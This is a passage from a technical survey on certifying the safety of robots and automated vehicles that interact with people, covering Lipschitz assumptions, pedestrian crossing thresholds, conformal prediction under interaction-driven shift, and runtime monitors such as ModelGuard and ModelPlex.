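If p changes by at most 0.35 per second of gap, a change of 0.01 s in the gap changes p by at most 0.0035. The effect of her decision on the expected score then also changes by at most that much. The scores vary with the gap too, but the engineer chooses B and can make it smooth. The engineer can therefore check finitely many gaps and use these bounds to cover the rest, just as for a smooth deterministic system.

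Suppose the checks establish that the expected score never rises by more than c in one step. If every starting state scores at most b and every dangerous state scores 1, the probability of reaching danger within T steps is at most

b + c·T.

With b = 0.001, c = 0.000001 and 1,000 steps, the limit is 0.002. Unlike forward invariance, this result allows some collisions, and the limit rises the longer the system runs.

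The 'never rises by more than c' condition has to hold given everything that has happened so far, and a pedestrian carries her threshold from one gap to the next. Suppose she refuses a gap of 4.0 s and later accepts one of 4.1 s. If her threshold is fixed and she judges gaps perfectly, it lies between those values. Her probability of crossing then rises from 0 to 1 within a tenth of a second, an average slope of 10 per second. The much gentler population curve no longer describes her. A car that meets each pedestrian for a single decision can still use that curve, but a delivery robot that meets the same office workers every day can't, unless their own misjudgements are large enough to keep their individual curves smooth.

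### Opinions that jump

Some models of how people influence one another's opinions also have thresholds. In the bounded-confidence model, each agent's opinion is a number, and at every step the agent adopts the average of all opinions within a fixed distance of its own. Krause invented the model in 1997, according to *Fixed points in models of continuous opinion dynamics under bounded confidence* (2008), and most researchers now call it the Hegselmann-Krause model.

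With a threshold of 0.2, two agents with opinions 0.4 and 0.6 are just close enough to influence each other, so both move to 0.5. If the second opinion is 0.6001 instead, they are too far apart and neither moves. Changing one opinion by 0.0001 has therefore changed the other agent's next opinion by 0.1, a slope of 1,000. At 0.600001 the slope is 100,000, and it grows without limit as the second opinion gets closer to 0.6 from above.

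If opinions change continuously instead of in steps, the equations may not determine what happens next. *Generalized solutions to bounded-confidence models* (2020) gives several examples with more than one solution from the same start, such as two agents exactly at the threshold, who may stay apart forever or start moving together at any moment. The barrier theorem in the first section requires exactly one solution, so it does not apply here. *Continuous-time Discontinuous Equations in Bounded Confidence Opinion Dynamics* (Ceragioli and Frasca, 2010) uses a broader notion of solution. Where the rate of change jumps, it allows any rate between the values on either side of the jump. A safety proof would then have to cover every such solution.

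Small errors can also make the model's long-run predictions wrong. Without noise, groups of agents whose opinions are further apart than the threshold never merge. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) cites a proof that small random disturbances destroy such groups and lead to near-consensus. A certificate that two groups will stay apart could therefore fail no matter how small the error in each step is.

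The Friedkin-Johnsen model has no threshold. Each agent takes a weighted average of everyone's opinions and mixes it with its own initial opinion:

x(t+1) = (I − Λ)·W·x(t) + Λ·x(0).

W contains the weights, Λ contains each agent's stubbornness, and I is the identity matrix. If two agents with equal weights and a stubbornness of 0.5 start at 0.4 and 0.6, the first moves to 0.45. If the second starts at 0.6001 instead, the first moves to 0.450025, so the slope is 0.25. The slope is the same everywhere because the model is linear.

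Xing, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations*, apply formal verification to the Friedkin-Johnsen model. They replace the continuous range of initial opinions and stubbornness values with a finite grid. If each step multiplies differences between opinions by a factor q below 1, and the grid adds an error of at most ε per step, the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the true and simplified opinions never exceeds ε/(1 − q). With ε = 0.01 and q = 0.5, the bound is 0.02.

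The verification checks whether a model with certain parameters could have produced a series of yes-or-no answers, not whether a system is safe. If no model on the grid fits the answers within the allowed error, no model in the original family does. If one fits, the family is only potentially consistent with them. The yes-or-no answers also reintroduce a threshold. With a cut-off of 0.5, opinions of 0.499 and 0.501 give opposite answers, so Xing and colleagues require the simplified model to stay close to the original in its answers as well as its opinions. The method works because the model is linear, but that isn't evidence that people revise their opinions linearly.

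### Weaker assumptions

A system without a global Lipschitz constant may still satisfy a weaker condition that supports part of the guarantee.

A local Lipschitz constant supports the whole guarantee if it holds on a region containing the entire safe set, because the certificate then keeps the system inside that region. But no such constant exists on a range of gaps that includes the threshold at which someone switches from rejecting gaps to accepting them. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, people began accepting gaps at 2 s, the smallest offered.

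A one-sided Lipschitz condition limits how fast two nearby histories can separate, but not how fast they can come together. If f(x) is the rate of change of the state x, the condition is

(x − y)·(f(x) − f(y)) ≤ L·|x − y|².

Dry friction satisfies the one-sided Lipschitz condition. It stops a sliding box abruptly, but two boxes sliding at slightly different speeds both end up at rest. A pedestrian who walks towards a stationary robot and always stops abruptly 2 m away also satisfies the condition. The distance between two histories then grows by a factor of at most e^(Lt) over time t, so engineers can still bound errors in long predictions. The condition doesn't cover the crossing threshold or the bounded-confidence model, where nearly identical situations can lead to different outcomes.

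If the dynamics are smooth except at known switches, engineers can prove the barrier conditions separately for each mode and then check that no switch makes h negative, which again gives a deterministic guarantee. When they know only the range in which a switch occurs, they can require the conditions to hold for both modes throughout that range. *Efficient Behavior-aware Control of Automated Vehicles at Crosswalks* (2020) models a pedestrian with such modes, but its switches to waiting and crossing are probabilistic.

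The list of switches has to be complete. That paper and *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) both assume that pedestrians decide at the start of a gap and keep to that decision until the gap ends. However, *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) reports that researchers have observed aborted crossings, in which people step out, judge the gap too small and return to the kerb. A proof without this switch would not cover the case in which a car accelerates behind a pedestrian who then turns back.

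Average smoothness allows a function to jump, even at unknown locations. *Functions with average smoothness* (Ashlagi, Gottlieb and Kontorovich, 2020) defines the local slope at a point as the steepest slope from there to any other point, then averages it over the distribution of the data. The paper also defines a weaker average, which is the largest value, over all t, of t times the probability that the local slope is at least t. For a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that jumps from 0 to 1 at the midpoint, the ordinary average is infinite, but the weaker one is 2.

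A limit on this weaker average makes it possible to bound a predictor's average error on new data from the same source. The bound shrinks slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/n^(1/(8d)) for n samples in d dimensions. Halving it takes 256 times as many samples in one dimension and about 4 billion times as many in four. Such a bound doesn't establish forward invariance, because with an average error of 0.01 m/s, up to one situation in 30 could still have an error of 0.3 m/s. Smooth crossing probabilities support a stronger guarantee, because the limit b + c·T applies to a whole run and not just to an average prediction.

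### Smooth models as conservative envelopes

Defenders of smooth models can reply that the model doesn't have to resemble the pedestrian, as long as it is never less dangerous. In the corridor, the proof needs only an upper limit on how fast the pedestrian approaches. Let W(d) be a smooth function that is at least as large as the true approach speed at every gap d. If the robot's own speed v satisfies

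v + W(d) ≤ α(d − 1),

the rate condition holds for the real pedestrian too. Her true speed may jump up and down below W(d) as often as it likes. The pedestrian who stops dead at 2 m has no Lipschitz constant, but a constant limit of 1.2 m/s covers her.

The same reasoning can justify a certificate for the bounded-confidence model. Each new opinion is an average of existing ones, so it can't lie above the highest or below the lowest. If a state is unsafe when someone's opinion exceeds 0.8, and nobody starts above 0.8, the system stays safe despite the jumps. These bounds don't help certify that two particular agents will never agree.

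The reply is sound if the envelope covers the worst case at every state the system can reach, including states that arise because people react to the robot. A curve fitted through the middle of the data does not, because about half of the behaviour lies on its dangerous side. The robot must also have a command that is safe against the worst case, and this requirement often restricts what it can do. The 60 cm distance between Crazyflies is such an envelope, and it rules out most of the formations that Shi and colleagues flew.

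Allowing for the worst case restricts a car even more at the kerb. If a car can brake at 5 m/s² and a pedestrian might step straight into its path at any moment, it may drive no faster than √(10·D) m/s at a distance of D metres, which is 10 m/s at 10 m and 3.2 m/s at 1 m. It would stop beside every person standing at the edge of the road. To let the car drive past, the engineer has to assume that nobody will step out when it is, say, 2 seconds away, but about five of the 603 people in the truck experiment accepted a gap of that size.

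## When other agents react to the certified system

The 603 people in the truck experiment all watched trucks that drove in the same way. If an engineer used their responses to decide how a car should drive past people at a kerb, the car would drive differently from those trucks, and people might cross differently in front of it. The certificate sets the policy, which changes how others behave, and the data behind the certificate do not contain the changed behaviour. New recordings do not solve this problem, because the engineer will use them to update the policy, and people will then react to the update.

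Interaction-driven shift is caused by the certified system itself, unlike the changes in traffic density and road visibility in *When Environments Shift* (2026), which have outside causes. Several recent methods for handling interaction-driven shift build on conformal prediction.

### Conformal prediction and its quantile rule

Conformal prediction turns a predictor's errors on held-out recordings into a region that contains the truth with a chosen probability. Take a model that predicts a pedestrian's path over the next five seconds. For each of N held-out recordings, the engineer computes a score, which is the largest distance at any moment between the predicted and the actual position. The engineer then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and picks the one in position

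k = (N + 1)·(1 − ε), rounded up,

where ε is the permitted share of misses. That score becomes the radius r. With 99 recordings and ε = 0.1, k is 90, so r is the 90th smallest score. With 8 recordings, k is 9, but there are only 8 scores, so the method returns an infinite radius.

The rule relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old scores and the new one is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This argument doesn't require equations of motion, a Lipschitz constant or any assumption about the quality of the predictor, although a bad predictor produces a large radius.

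The planner uses the radius r as a margin. If the car must stay 0.8 m away from the pedestrian, it plans a path that stays at least 0.8 + r metres from her predicted position at every moment. The pedestrian paths that stay within r of the prediction form a tube, and as long as she stays in it, the car is at least 0.8 m from her.

Exchangeability holds if the recorded runs and the new one come from the same process. Suppose the engineer recorded pedestrians around a car that kept 4 m away, and 90% of them stayed within 0.5 m of the prediction. With r = 0.5, the car is now allowed to pass at 1.3 m. Some people will jump aside when it does, so their scores will come from a different process than the 99 recorded scores. The 90% figure, which still holds for the car that kept 4 m away, therefore does not apply at the new distance.

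### Carrying a certificate over to a new policy

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) treats each policy update as a disturbance of limited size. In each episode, the car carries out its current plan many times, and the engineer computes a conformal radius q from the new recordings. The engineer then enlarges q by an upper bound on how much people can change their behaviour in response to the next plan. A plan is a fixed list of commands for the whole run, so the car does not adjust to what the pedestrian does.

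The limit comes from a Lipschitz assumption about both agents. From one step to the next, differences in the car's state x, the pedestrian's state y and the car's command u may grow only as follows:

- Car: |Δx| next ≤ a·|Δx| + b·|Δu|
- Pedestrian: |Δy| next ≤ c·|Δy| + d·|Δx| + g·|Δu|

The comparison holds the pedestrian's intentions fixed and requires the same person to respond only slightly differently to two slightly different cars. The pedestrian with a private threshold does not meet this requirement.

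If no command in the new plan differs from the old one by more than Δu, adding up the differences over T steps shows that the car's path shifts by at most A·Δu and the pedestrian's by at most β_T·Δu, where

A = b·(1 + a + … + a^(T−1)),

β_T = (d·A + g)·(1 + c + … + c^(T−1)).

The sensitivity β_T is therefore a limit on how far the pedestrian's path can move per unit of change in the plan. A score can rise by no more than the path moves, so the next radius has to be at least

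q + β_T·|new plan − old plan|.

There is a difficulty here, because the new plan depends on the new radius. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues solve it in two ways. One searches for the smallest radius that satisfies the inequality and runs the planner for every candidate. The other assumes that the planner is Lipschitz too, so that its commands change by at most L_U per metre of radius. With the gain κ = β_T·L_U, the requirement becomes

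r_new ≥ q + κ·|r_new − r_old|,

and for κ below 1 the smallest solution is

- r_new = (q + κ·r_old)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r_old,
- r_new = (q − κ·r_old)/(1 − κ) if q > r_old.

With an old radius of 2 m, a new quantile of 1 m and a gain of 0.5, the first formula gives a new radius of (1 + 1)/1.5 = 1.33 m. The radius has fallen by 0.67 m, so people may deviate by up to 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.33 m more, and adding this to the quantile gives 1.33 m. If the true gain is 1, they may deviate by up to 0.67 m more. The bound then requires 1.67 m, so the certificate no longer follows. The correct radius for that gain is 1.5 m.

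The second formula shows why κ must stay below 1. When the radius must grow, each extra metre changes the plan, and the other agents' reaction to that change cancels κ metres of the gain. At κ = 1 the reaction cancels the entire gain, so no radius is large enough.

The method also needs a starting radius that engineers already know to be safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues say engineers can usually find one by choosing a radius large enough for any plan the car might follow. This is the worst-case envelope from the previous section, and it has the same drawback. A pedestrian who can run at 3 m/s may be 15 m away after five seconds, and the first plan has to leave room for that. The method can then reduce an overcautious starting radius, provided that a plan exists at that radius.

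Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues aim for 95% confidence that their recordings yield a tube that will contain at least 90% of new runs. This requires a slightly higher quantile than the basic rule uses. With 1,000 runs, they take the 939th smallest score instead of the 901st. The 95% confidence applies to each update separately, so over 20 updates, the confidence that every radius was valid could be as low as 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

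### When the radius settles

An engineer would like the radius to settle at a fixed point, where the plan made for a radius leads people to deviate by exactly that radius at the chosen quantile. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that such a point exists and prove that, apart from sampling error, the distance to it after each episode is at most the previous distance multiplied by

2κ/(1 − κ).

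This factor is below 1 only if κ is below one third. With κ = 0.2, the distance at least halves each time. With κ = 0.5, the factor is 2 and the proof gives no guarantee. Sampling error can also leave the radius up to C/(1 − 3κ) from the fixed point, where C is the largest error in the quantile. If C is 5 cm and κ is 0.3, this bound is half a metre.

The safety guarantee for each episode does not depend on this limit. The limit is stricter than many cases need because it allows for the second formula, which can overshoot. If the quantiles are exact, a radius that starts above the fixed point uses only the first formula and stays above the fixed point. Each update then multiplies its distance from the fixed point by at most 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1 when κ < 1. Starting from a large radius therefore helps with convergence as well as safety.

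### How strongly do people react?

The method depends on β_T, and the formula for β_T gives very large values. The paper's first simulation is a convenient test because the pedestrian's equations are known. She walks at 0.5 m/s, plus a velocity directly away from the car that is 1 m/s when the car is very close and 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m away. As long as the gap stays above 0.8 m, the constants for steps of 0.1 s are a = 1, b = 0.1, c = 1.076, d = 0.076 and g = 0. Over 50 steps, A is 5 and β_T is about 190. The bound would then allow a change of 0.1 m/s in the car's velocity to shift her path by 19 m, although the car's effect on her velocity can move her at most 5 m in that time.

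The gain is just as extreme. If the radius constrains the car's route, changing the radius by 1 m moves the route by at least 1 m at some moment. That takes a velocity change of at least 0.2 m/s over five seconds, so κ is at least 38. With a gain that large, a radius of 2 m with a quantile of 1 m would fall by less than 3 cm per episode, even where the first formula still has a solution. The simulation must have used a much smaller gain, since the published update rule requires κ below 1.

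In an appendix, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be overly conservative even for moderate T and suggest estimating the constants from data. The engineer makes plans for several radii, observes how people respond to each, and takes the steepest change between any two radii. Unlike the estimates discussed earlier, this method does not need exponentially more data as the number of agents grows, because the radius is a single number.

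The estimate also lowers the guarantee's confidence. The paper subtracts the estimate's failure probability, so 95% confidence would become 90% if that probability were 5%. It cites Huang and colleagues to claim that such estimates are upper bounds with a stated confidence, under mild assumptions about how densely the samples lie. But the steepest slope between samples can be too low, as explained earlier, and correcting for that requires a limit on how sharply people's reactions can change, which cannot be determined from the data.

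The experiment is also hard to carry out with people. The bound compares the same person's behavior across runs with the same intentions, and only a simulator can replay a run with the intentions unchanged. The tested radii also include small ones that the method has not yet certified, so on a real road the engineer would have to drive close to people before knowing whether that is safe.

### A pedestrian who is pushed away, and drones that cooperate

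In the car and pedestrian simulation, the predictor omits the push by design. Each episode had 1,000 runs. Both versions of the method reduced the radius to about 0.78 m and met the 90% target, both for the share of runs in the tube and for the share without a safety violation.

Naive recalibration uses the new quantile as the next radius, without allowing for reactions. Its tube coverage fell to near zero in the early episodes and recovered once the radius stopped changing. Coverage fell so steeply because the simulated pedestrians all react alike. Random drift adds only about 11 cm by the end of a run, so when the car comes closer, nearly everyone leaves the tube together. Real people differ more, so their coverage would probably fall more gradually. Two other rules that never updated their quantile also had tube coverage near zero, at a radius of about 0.54 m.

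These figures count pedestrians who left the tube, not collisions. This pedestrian always moves directly away from the car, so her deviations tend to make the encounter safer. The simulation clearly shows that the 90% claim fails without the added radius, but it is weaker evidence of how often people would get hurt. A harder test would include pedestrians who freeze or step the wrong way.

The second simulation put one drone among five others, with 200 runs per episode. The radius fell from 8 m to 3.82 m after one update and to 1.02 m after five. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues set κ to 0.6, above the limit in their convergence proof. The radius still settled, as one would expect from the argument about starting from above. Tube coverage stayed above 90%.

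None of these runs had a collision under any rule in the comparison, including the naive one. The paper attributes this to the other drones' training. They had learned together to avoid collisions, on the assumption that every drone would do the same, so they barely changed their behaviour when the first drone changed its plan. The fleets of Qin and colleagues rely on the same kind of mutual avoidance for their safety. The experiment shows that the method can make a drone less cautious with no visible loss of safety, but it cannot show that the added radius prevents accidents.

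The paper's method for handling five drones at once also has a gap. It computes a quantile for each drone, uses the largest, and concludes that safety holds for all of them simultaneously. But if each drone leaves its tube in the 10% of runs it is allowed, and no two do so in the same run, at least one is outside in 50% of runs. Taking the worst score across the drones in each run, then computing the quantile of those scores, would close the gap. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) does something similar for teams of cooperating robots. It combines the scores of all robots of one type into a single score per mission, which also allows the robots' errors to depend on one another.

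Cherenson and Panagou likewise add a sensitivity term whenever a margin changes. They use the robots' dynamics and coordination algorithms to derive conditions for bounding this term. An operator who designed the whole team can use these conditions, but nobody has equivalent ones for pedestrians.

### Iterating to a fixed point

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, leave out the added radius. They deploy a controller, record how the other agents respond, recalibrate, and repeat until the radii stop changing. To stabilize the process, they average each new radius with the previous one, giving the new one a weight of 80 or 90% in their main experiments.

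Their convergence proof treats one round as a map from one distribution of runs to the next. It measures the distance between two distributions by how far runs have to move, on average, to turn one into the other. Let L_CP be the Lipschitz constant of the step from distribution to radius, and L_MPC that of the step from radius to new distribution. If

L_MPC·L_CP < 1,

every round brings any two distributions closer together, and the process converges to a single fixed point. This limit is looser than one third because no added radius has to settle along with the quantile. The price is that the 1 − ε guarantee applies at the fixed point, and the proof offers nothing for the rounds before it.

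Comparing distributions rather than individuals helps because, as the previous section showed, a distribution can change smoothly even when each person has a threshold. But its quantiles can still jump. Suppose 9.9% of pedestrians step out, ending up 1.3 m from the prediction, and everyone else stays within 0.1 m. The radius for 90% coverage is 0.1 m. If the share rises to 10.1%, the radius becomes 1.3 m. Pedestrians have moved by only 2.4 mm on average, so L_CP is at least 500. Binny and Dixit argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions, but those assumptions would have to rule out this example.

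The justification for L_MPC is also incomplete. It relies on the fact that the solution of a well-behaved planning problem changes smoothly with its constraints. That covers the car's own plan, but L_MPC also includes other agents' reactions to that plan.

In the simulations, two or three vehicles crossed a circle, and each method had 200 test runs. A run counted as a success if the first vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and no vehicles collided. A miss is a prediction whose region did not contain the true position.

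| Method | Collisions, 2 vehicles | Misses (limit 15%) | Success | Collisions, 3 vehicles | Misses (limit 10%) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction regions | 43.0% | – | 57.0% | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| One calibration | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated calibration and retraining | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

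The single-calibration row shows that the shift caused by interaction can make prediction regions either too large or too small. With two vehicles, the regions were far too large, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles that all used prediction regions, the regions were far too small and missed four times as often as the limit allowed.

The paper's headline improvement of up to 9.6% is the relative difference between success rates of 97.0% and 88.5%, and it came from the version that also retrained the predictor in every round. With three vehicles, repeated calibration alone had a slightly lower success rate than a single calibration. It also missed slightly more often than the limit allowed. When Binny and Dixit ran it past the stopping point, the regions began to change again, and they conclude that its fixed point is unstable. Stopping when two successive radii are close therefore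 doesn't establish that the process has converged.

Some of the rounds before convergence were also unsafe. With two vehicles, repeated calibration began without any margin, and 42.5% of runs in that first round ended in a collision. The collision rate fell to zero in the next round, rose to 6.5% in the one after that, and was 0.5% in the last. These collisions were simulated, but the risk of similar ones among people is a strong reason to start with a large radius and add an allowance at every update, as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do.

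### Reweighting old recordings

Another approach relies on engineers knowing exactly how they have changed their own policy. If close passes made up 1% of the old runs and will make up 50% of the new ones, engineers can count each recorded close pass 50 times when computing the quantile. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) builds on this approach, and it too assumes that a safe policy is available at the start.

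Reweighting does not require a limit on how sharply people react. It would work even for the pedestrian with a threshold, as long as people respond to what the car does in a given run and not to its reputation. But the old policy must have taken every action the new one will take. If it never passed closely, there is no data on close passes to reweight. Reweighting therefore can't be used with the method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, which uses fixed lists of commands. The weights can also become extremely large over a long run. If the new policy is twice as likely to make each of 50 successive choices, the run needs a weight of 2⁵⁰, about a million billion. *Conformal Policy Control* cites the difficulty of computing such quantities, particularly in high dimensions, as an obstacle to using these methods in practice.

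### A planner that seeks out its model's errors

Even if the model includes other agents' reactions, the planner may choose situations where the model underestimates risk. Suppose 1,000 routes are equally risky, but the model slightly overestimates the risk of some and underestimates the risk of others. The planner picks the route with the lowest predicted risk, which is the one whose risk the model underestimates most. The model's average error is therefore a poor guide to its error on that route.

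*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) gives an example in which this effect is as strong as possible. An agent makes a series of yes-or-no choices, say 20, and then receives a reward with some probability. The model is trained on runs in which the choices were random. For every sequence except "no" 20 times in a row, the chance of a reward is 50%, as the model predicts. For that one sequence, the true chance is 25%, but the model predicts 75%. Only about one recorded run in a million contains that sequence, so the model's average error is tiny, but the planner always chooses it because its predicted chance of a reward is the highest.

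Suwandi proves how much of a model's accuracy on recorded data carries over when a planner chooses the actions. The results are theoretical and cover settings with finitely many actions, observations and steps. Let η be the model's average excess prediction loss per recorded run, in bits, over the best possible predictor for those data. Let C be the largest factor by which the planner's policy makes any situation more likely than it was in the data. The excess loss under the planner's policy is then at most C·η. In the example, C is 2²⁰, which fully offsets the rarity of the sequence.

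A single unexplored situation makes C infinite, so Suwandi also proves a bound that tolerates a few of them. For any event, such as a collision, the predicted and the true probability under the same policy differ by at most

δ + √(0.35·c·η).

Here c is a factor that the engineer picks, and δ is the probability that a run reaches a situation more than c times as likely as in the data. With η = 0.001 bits per run, c = 10 and δ = 0.01, the difference is at most 0.07. If the predicted collision risk is 1%, the actual risk could then be almost 8%. To bring the difference down to 0.001, η would have to be below 0.0000003 bits per run, even if δ were zero.

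The bound transfers accuracy only to situations that the data cover reasonably well. In situations missing from the data, a model with no error on the recordings can still be completely wrong. The bound is nearly as weak for rare situations. If pedestrians stumbled in one recorded run in 1,000, the model's loss after a stumble can be 1,000 times the average, at the moment when accurate prediction matters most.

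When a rare kind of person is in a rare situation, the effects on the loss can multiply. If 1% of pedestrians are of an unusual kind, and the planner chooses a situation 20 times as often as it appears in the data, the loss for those pedestrians can be up to 2,000 times the average. The factor can reach 2,000 only when a pedestrian's earlier behaviour has already revealed their kind. Before that, even the best possible predictor cannot tell which kind they are, and the factor stays at 20. Suwandi proves that this multiplication is unavoidable in general by constructing infinitely many environments in which it occurs.

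Both C and δ depend on how the real environment behaves, and Suwandi does not claim that engineers can estimate them from an arbitrary data set. Knuth and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping plans within a trusted domain close to the data, but they do so only for a robot's own motion.

Engineers can keep C small by using the new policy in some of the recorded runs. If it controls 5% of them from start to finish, C is at most 20. The policy is still uncertified during those runs, which is acceptable in a simulator or on a closed track. But people on a closed track know they are in a test, and the drivers studied by Unni and colleagues seem to have changed their behaviour because of a label alone.

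## Detecting that an assumption has failed

Engineers often get their first data on how strangers react to a certified robot only after it is in use. A runtime monitor is a program that checks during operation whether observations are still consistent with the certificate's assumptions. Monitors test different things, so engineers can draw different conclusions when there is no alarm.

| What the monitor tests | What follows if it stays silent | What remains open |
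|---|---|---|
| Could the model have produced this recording? | The model can explain events so far, within a stated error | Whether the next step will fit too |
| Do any two observations differ by more than the Lipschitz constant allows? | No recorded pair refutes the constant | Whether behaviour is steeper elsewhere |
| Have prediction errors changed distribution? | A large and lasting change is unlikely | Small changes, recent changes and single large errors |
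| Is danger already near? | No forecast path leads to danger soon | Whether the forecasts are right |

### Searching for an explanation

*ModelGuard* (Carpenter, Ivanov and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that tests whether a model could have produced a trace, a recording of a system's inputs u and outputs y. The model is a function G(x, u) with adjustable parameters x, such as a vehicle's unknown position and speed. The trace is consistent with the model if, for some permitted x, every model output is within ε of the recorded one.

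ModelGuard picks random parameter values x and runs the model. If the output matches the trace to within ε, the tool labels the trace consistent and stops. This label is certain because x explains the trace. If the largest mismatch is ε + m, with m > 0, no parameters within a distance m/L of x can explain the trace either, where L is a Lipschitz constant of the model. The tool rules out that neighbourhood and draws again. Its confidence that the trace is inconsistent is the share of the parameter space ruled out so far.

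In the simplest case study, L is 3.47, ε is 0.005 and the parameters are a position and a velocity, with ranges of 1.8 and 0.14. A sample that misses by 0.105 rules out a square with sides of 0.058, which is 1.3% of the parameter space.

The neighbourhoods overlap, and computing their combined size exactly could require comparing every pair. ModelGuard instead calculates a lower bound that is too high with probability at most δ. The published formula for this bound contains a small error. For K samples, it divides by δ − 2·exp(−2Kc²), which is zero for the stated c. The proof also works with a slightly larger c, which avoids the division by zero.

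Carpenter and colleagues tested the tool on neural-network models of three vehicles. One comes from mountain car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car has to climb a steep hill.

| | Mountain car | Underwater vehicle | Model racing car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 40 simulated, half with added noise | 36 simulated, half with a damaged fin | 88 from a real laser rangefinder |
| Labelled inconsistent | 20 | 15 | 33 |
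| Average confidence in that label | above 0.9 | above 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| Average time per sample | 2.2 µs | 4.8 µs | 10.6 µs |

The paper gives these totals but not how many faulty traces the tool detected. For mountain car, the number of inconsistent labels equals the number of noisy traces, which suggests good detection but doesn't prove it. For the underwater vehicle, the tool detected at most 15 of the 18 damaged-fin traces, since it labelled 21 traces consistent and only 18 came from undamaged runs. The model can reproduce the extra traces with suitable parameters, so the tool was correct to label them consistent. This kind of monitor therefore cannot detect damage whose effects the model can reproduce.

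The racing-car data contain no known faults to count. The tool in that study also ignored the four worst-fitting of 21 laser beams, because beams often go missing. An unexpected obstacle that affected only four beams would therefore not count against the model.

ModelGuard found explanations for consistent traces in less than half a second, but took too long to reach high confidence that a trace was inconsistent for use on a moving vehicle. The racing car's parameter space has a volume of about 47, and L is 64. If every sample missed by 0.5, each would rule out a volume of less than a millionth. Covering the space without overlap would take about 54 million samples and almost ten minutes.

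Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest treating a trace as suspect if no explanation is found quickly. They applied this to recordings of four runs, two of which ended in a crash. An alarm set to go off when more than two thirds of the last second was inconsistent would have sounded 3 seconds before the car crashed. That would often be early enough, but four runs and a hypothetical alarm threshold provide little evidence of how often such a monitor would miss a crash or raise a false alarm.

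ModelGuard assumes that the model is Lipschitz continuous. This is reasonable for a neural network because engineers can bound its Lipschitz constant from its weights, although too low a value would make the stated confidence too high. The tool does not test whether the real system is Lipschitz continuous. A real pedestrian might switch abruptly between waiting and crossing at a 3-second gap. If the pedestrian model can produce both behaviors with suitable parameters, ModelGuard will find parameters that fit each trace and raise no alarm, even though the certificate's Lipschitz assumption is false.

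### Monitors derived from the proof

ModelPlex derives the monitor from the verified model. It is part of KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that researchers have used to verify ground robots, railway systems and an aircraft collision-avoidance system (Platzer, 2019, *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*). The engineer first proves that every run of the model from a permitted start is safe. ModelPlex then produces a formula that compares the measured states before and after a step and is true only if the model allows that step. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which verifies a set of safety rules for self-driving cars, explains that the proof covers every state the model can reach, so if every step so far has passed this check, the proof also covers the state the car has just reached.

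In the corridor, suppose the model allows any pedestrian acceleration up to 3 m/s². The ModelPlex formula then limits the change in her speed to 0.3 m/s over 0.1 seconds, so a jump from 0.9 to 1.3 m/s triggers the alarm after a single step. Checking the formula takes only arithmetic, without the parameter search that ModelGuard needs, but the model must be written as explicit equations. ModelGuard needs only a program that it can run.

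Measurement noise weakens the test. If each speed reading can be off by 0.05 m/s, an engineer who wants no false alarms has to accept measured changes of up to 0.4 m/s, so a true change of almost 0.5 m/s can pass. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* addresses how to build such monitors when sensors do not reveal the exact state.

A slope monitor must also allow for sensor error. With an assumed constant of 0.5 m/s per metre and the same sensor, two readings taken 0.1 m apart refute the constant only if they differ by more than 0.15 m/s. If the monitor raises no alarm, that is only weak evidence for the constant, because no finite set of data can confirm a Lipschitz constant.

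ModelPlex can run for a long time without raising an alarm and then raise one too late. If the model assumes that pedestrians always step aside, it passes every test until a pedestrian fails to do so, and by then the robot may be close. A model that allows pedestrians to do almost anything rarely triggers alarms, but the robot has to be as cautious as the worst-case envelopes require.

### Widening the forecast

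A monitor can also adjust the robot's forecasts gradually instead of raising an alarm. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use a common model of human motion in which a person picks an action u with probability proportional to

exp(β·Q(u)).

Q(u) measures how well action u serves the person's presumed goal. With a large β, she almost always takes the best action, and with β = 0, every permitted action is equally likely. Researchers usually interpret β as the person's rationality. Fisac and colleagues instead treat it as a measure of how well the model currently describes her, because someone who walks around a puddle that the robot can't see is acting rationally even though the model predicts her badly.

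After every observed action, the program multiplies the probability of each candidate β by the action's probability under that β, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a pedestrian can go straight on (Q = 0) or step left or right (Q = −1), and the candidates are β = 0 and β = 3, each with a probability of 50%. A step to the left has a probability of 33% under the first and 4.5% under the second. If she steps left, the probability of β = 0 rises to 88%, and the forecast probability of another step left rises from 19% to 30%. A second step left raises the probability of β = 0 to 98%. Fisac and colleagues found that about ten candidate values were enough. Their program also moves the probabilities slowly back towards equality, so that old observations count for less.

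They recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter that had to cross the same space. For comparison, they ran the same planner with β fixed at 0.05 and at 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three versions performed about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill missing from the robot's map, the adaptive version nearly always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner, while both fixed versions came closer to the people. When people headed for an unknown goal, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive version was several seconds faster. They also flew a real Crazyflie around a person.

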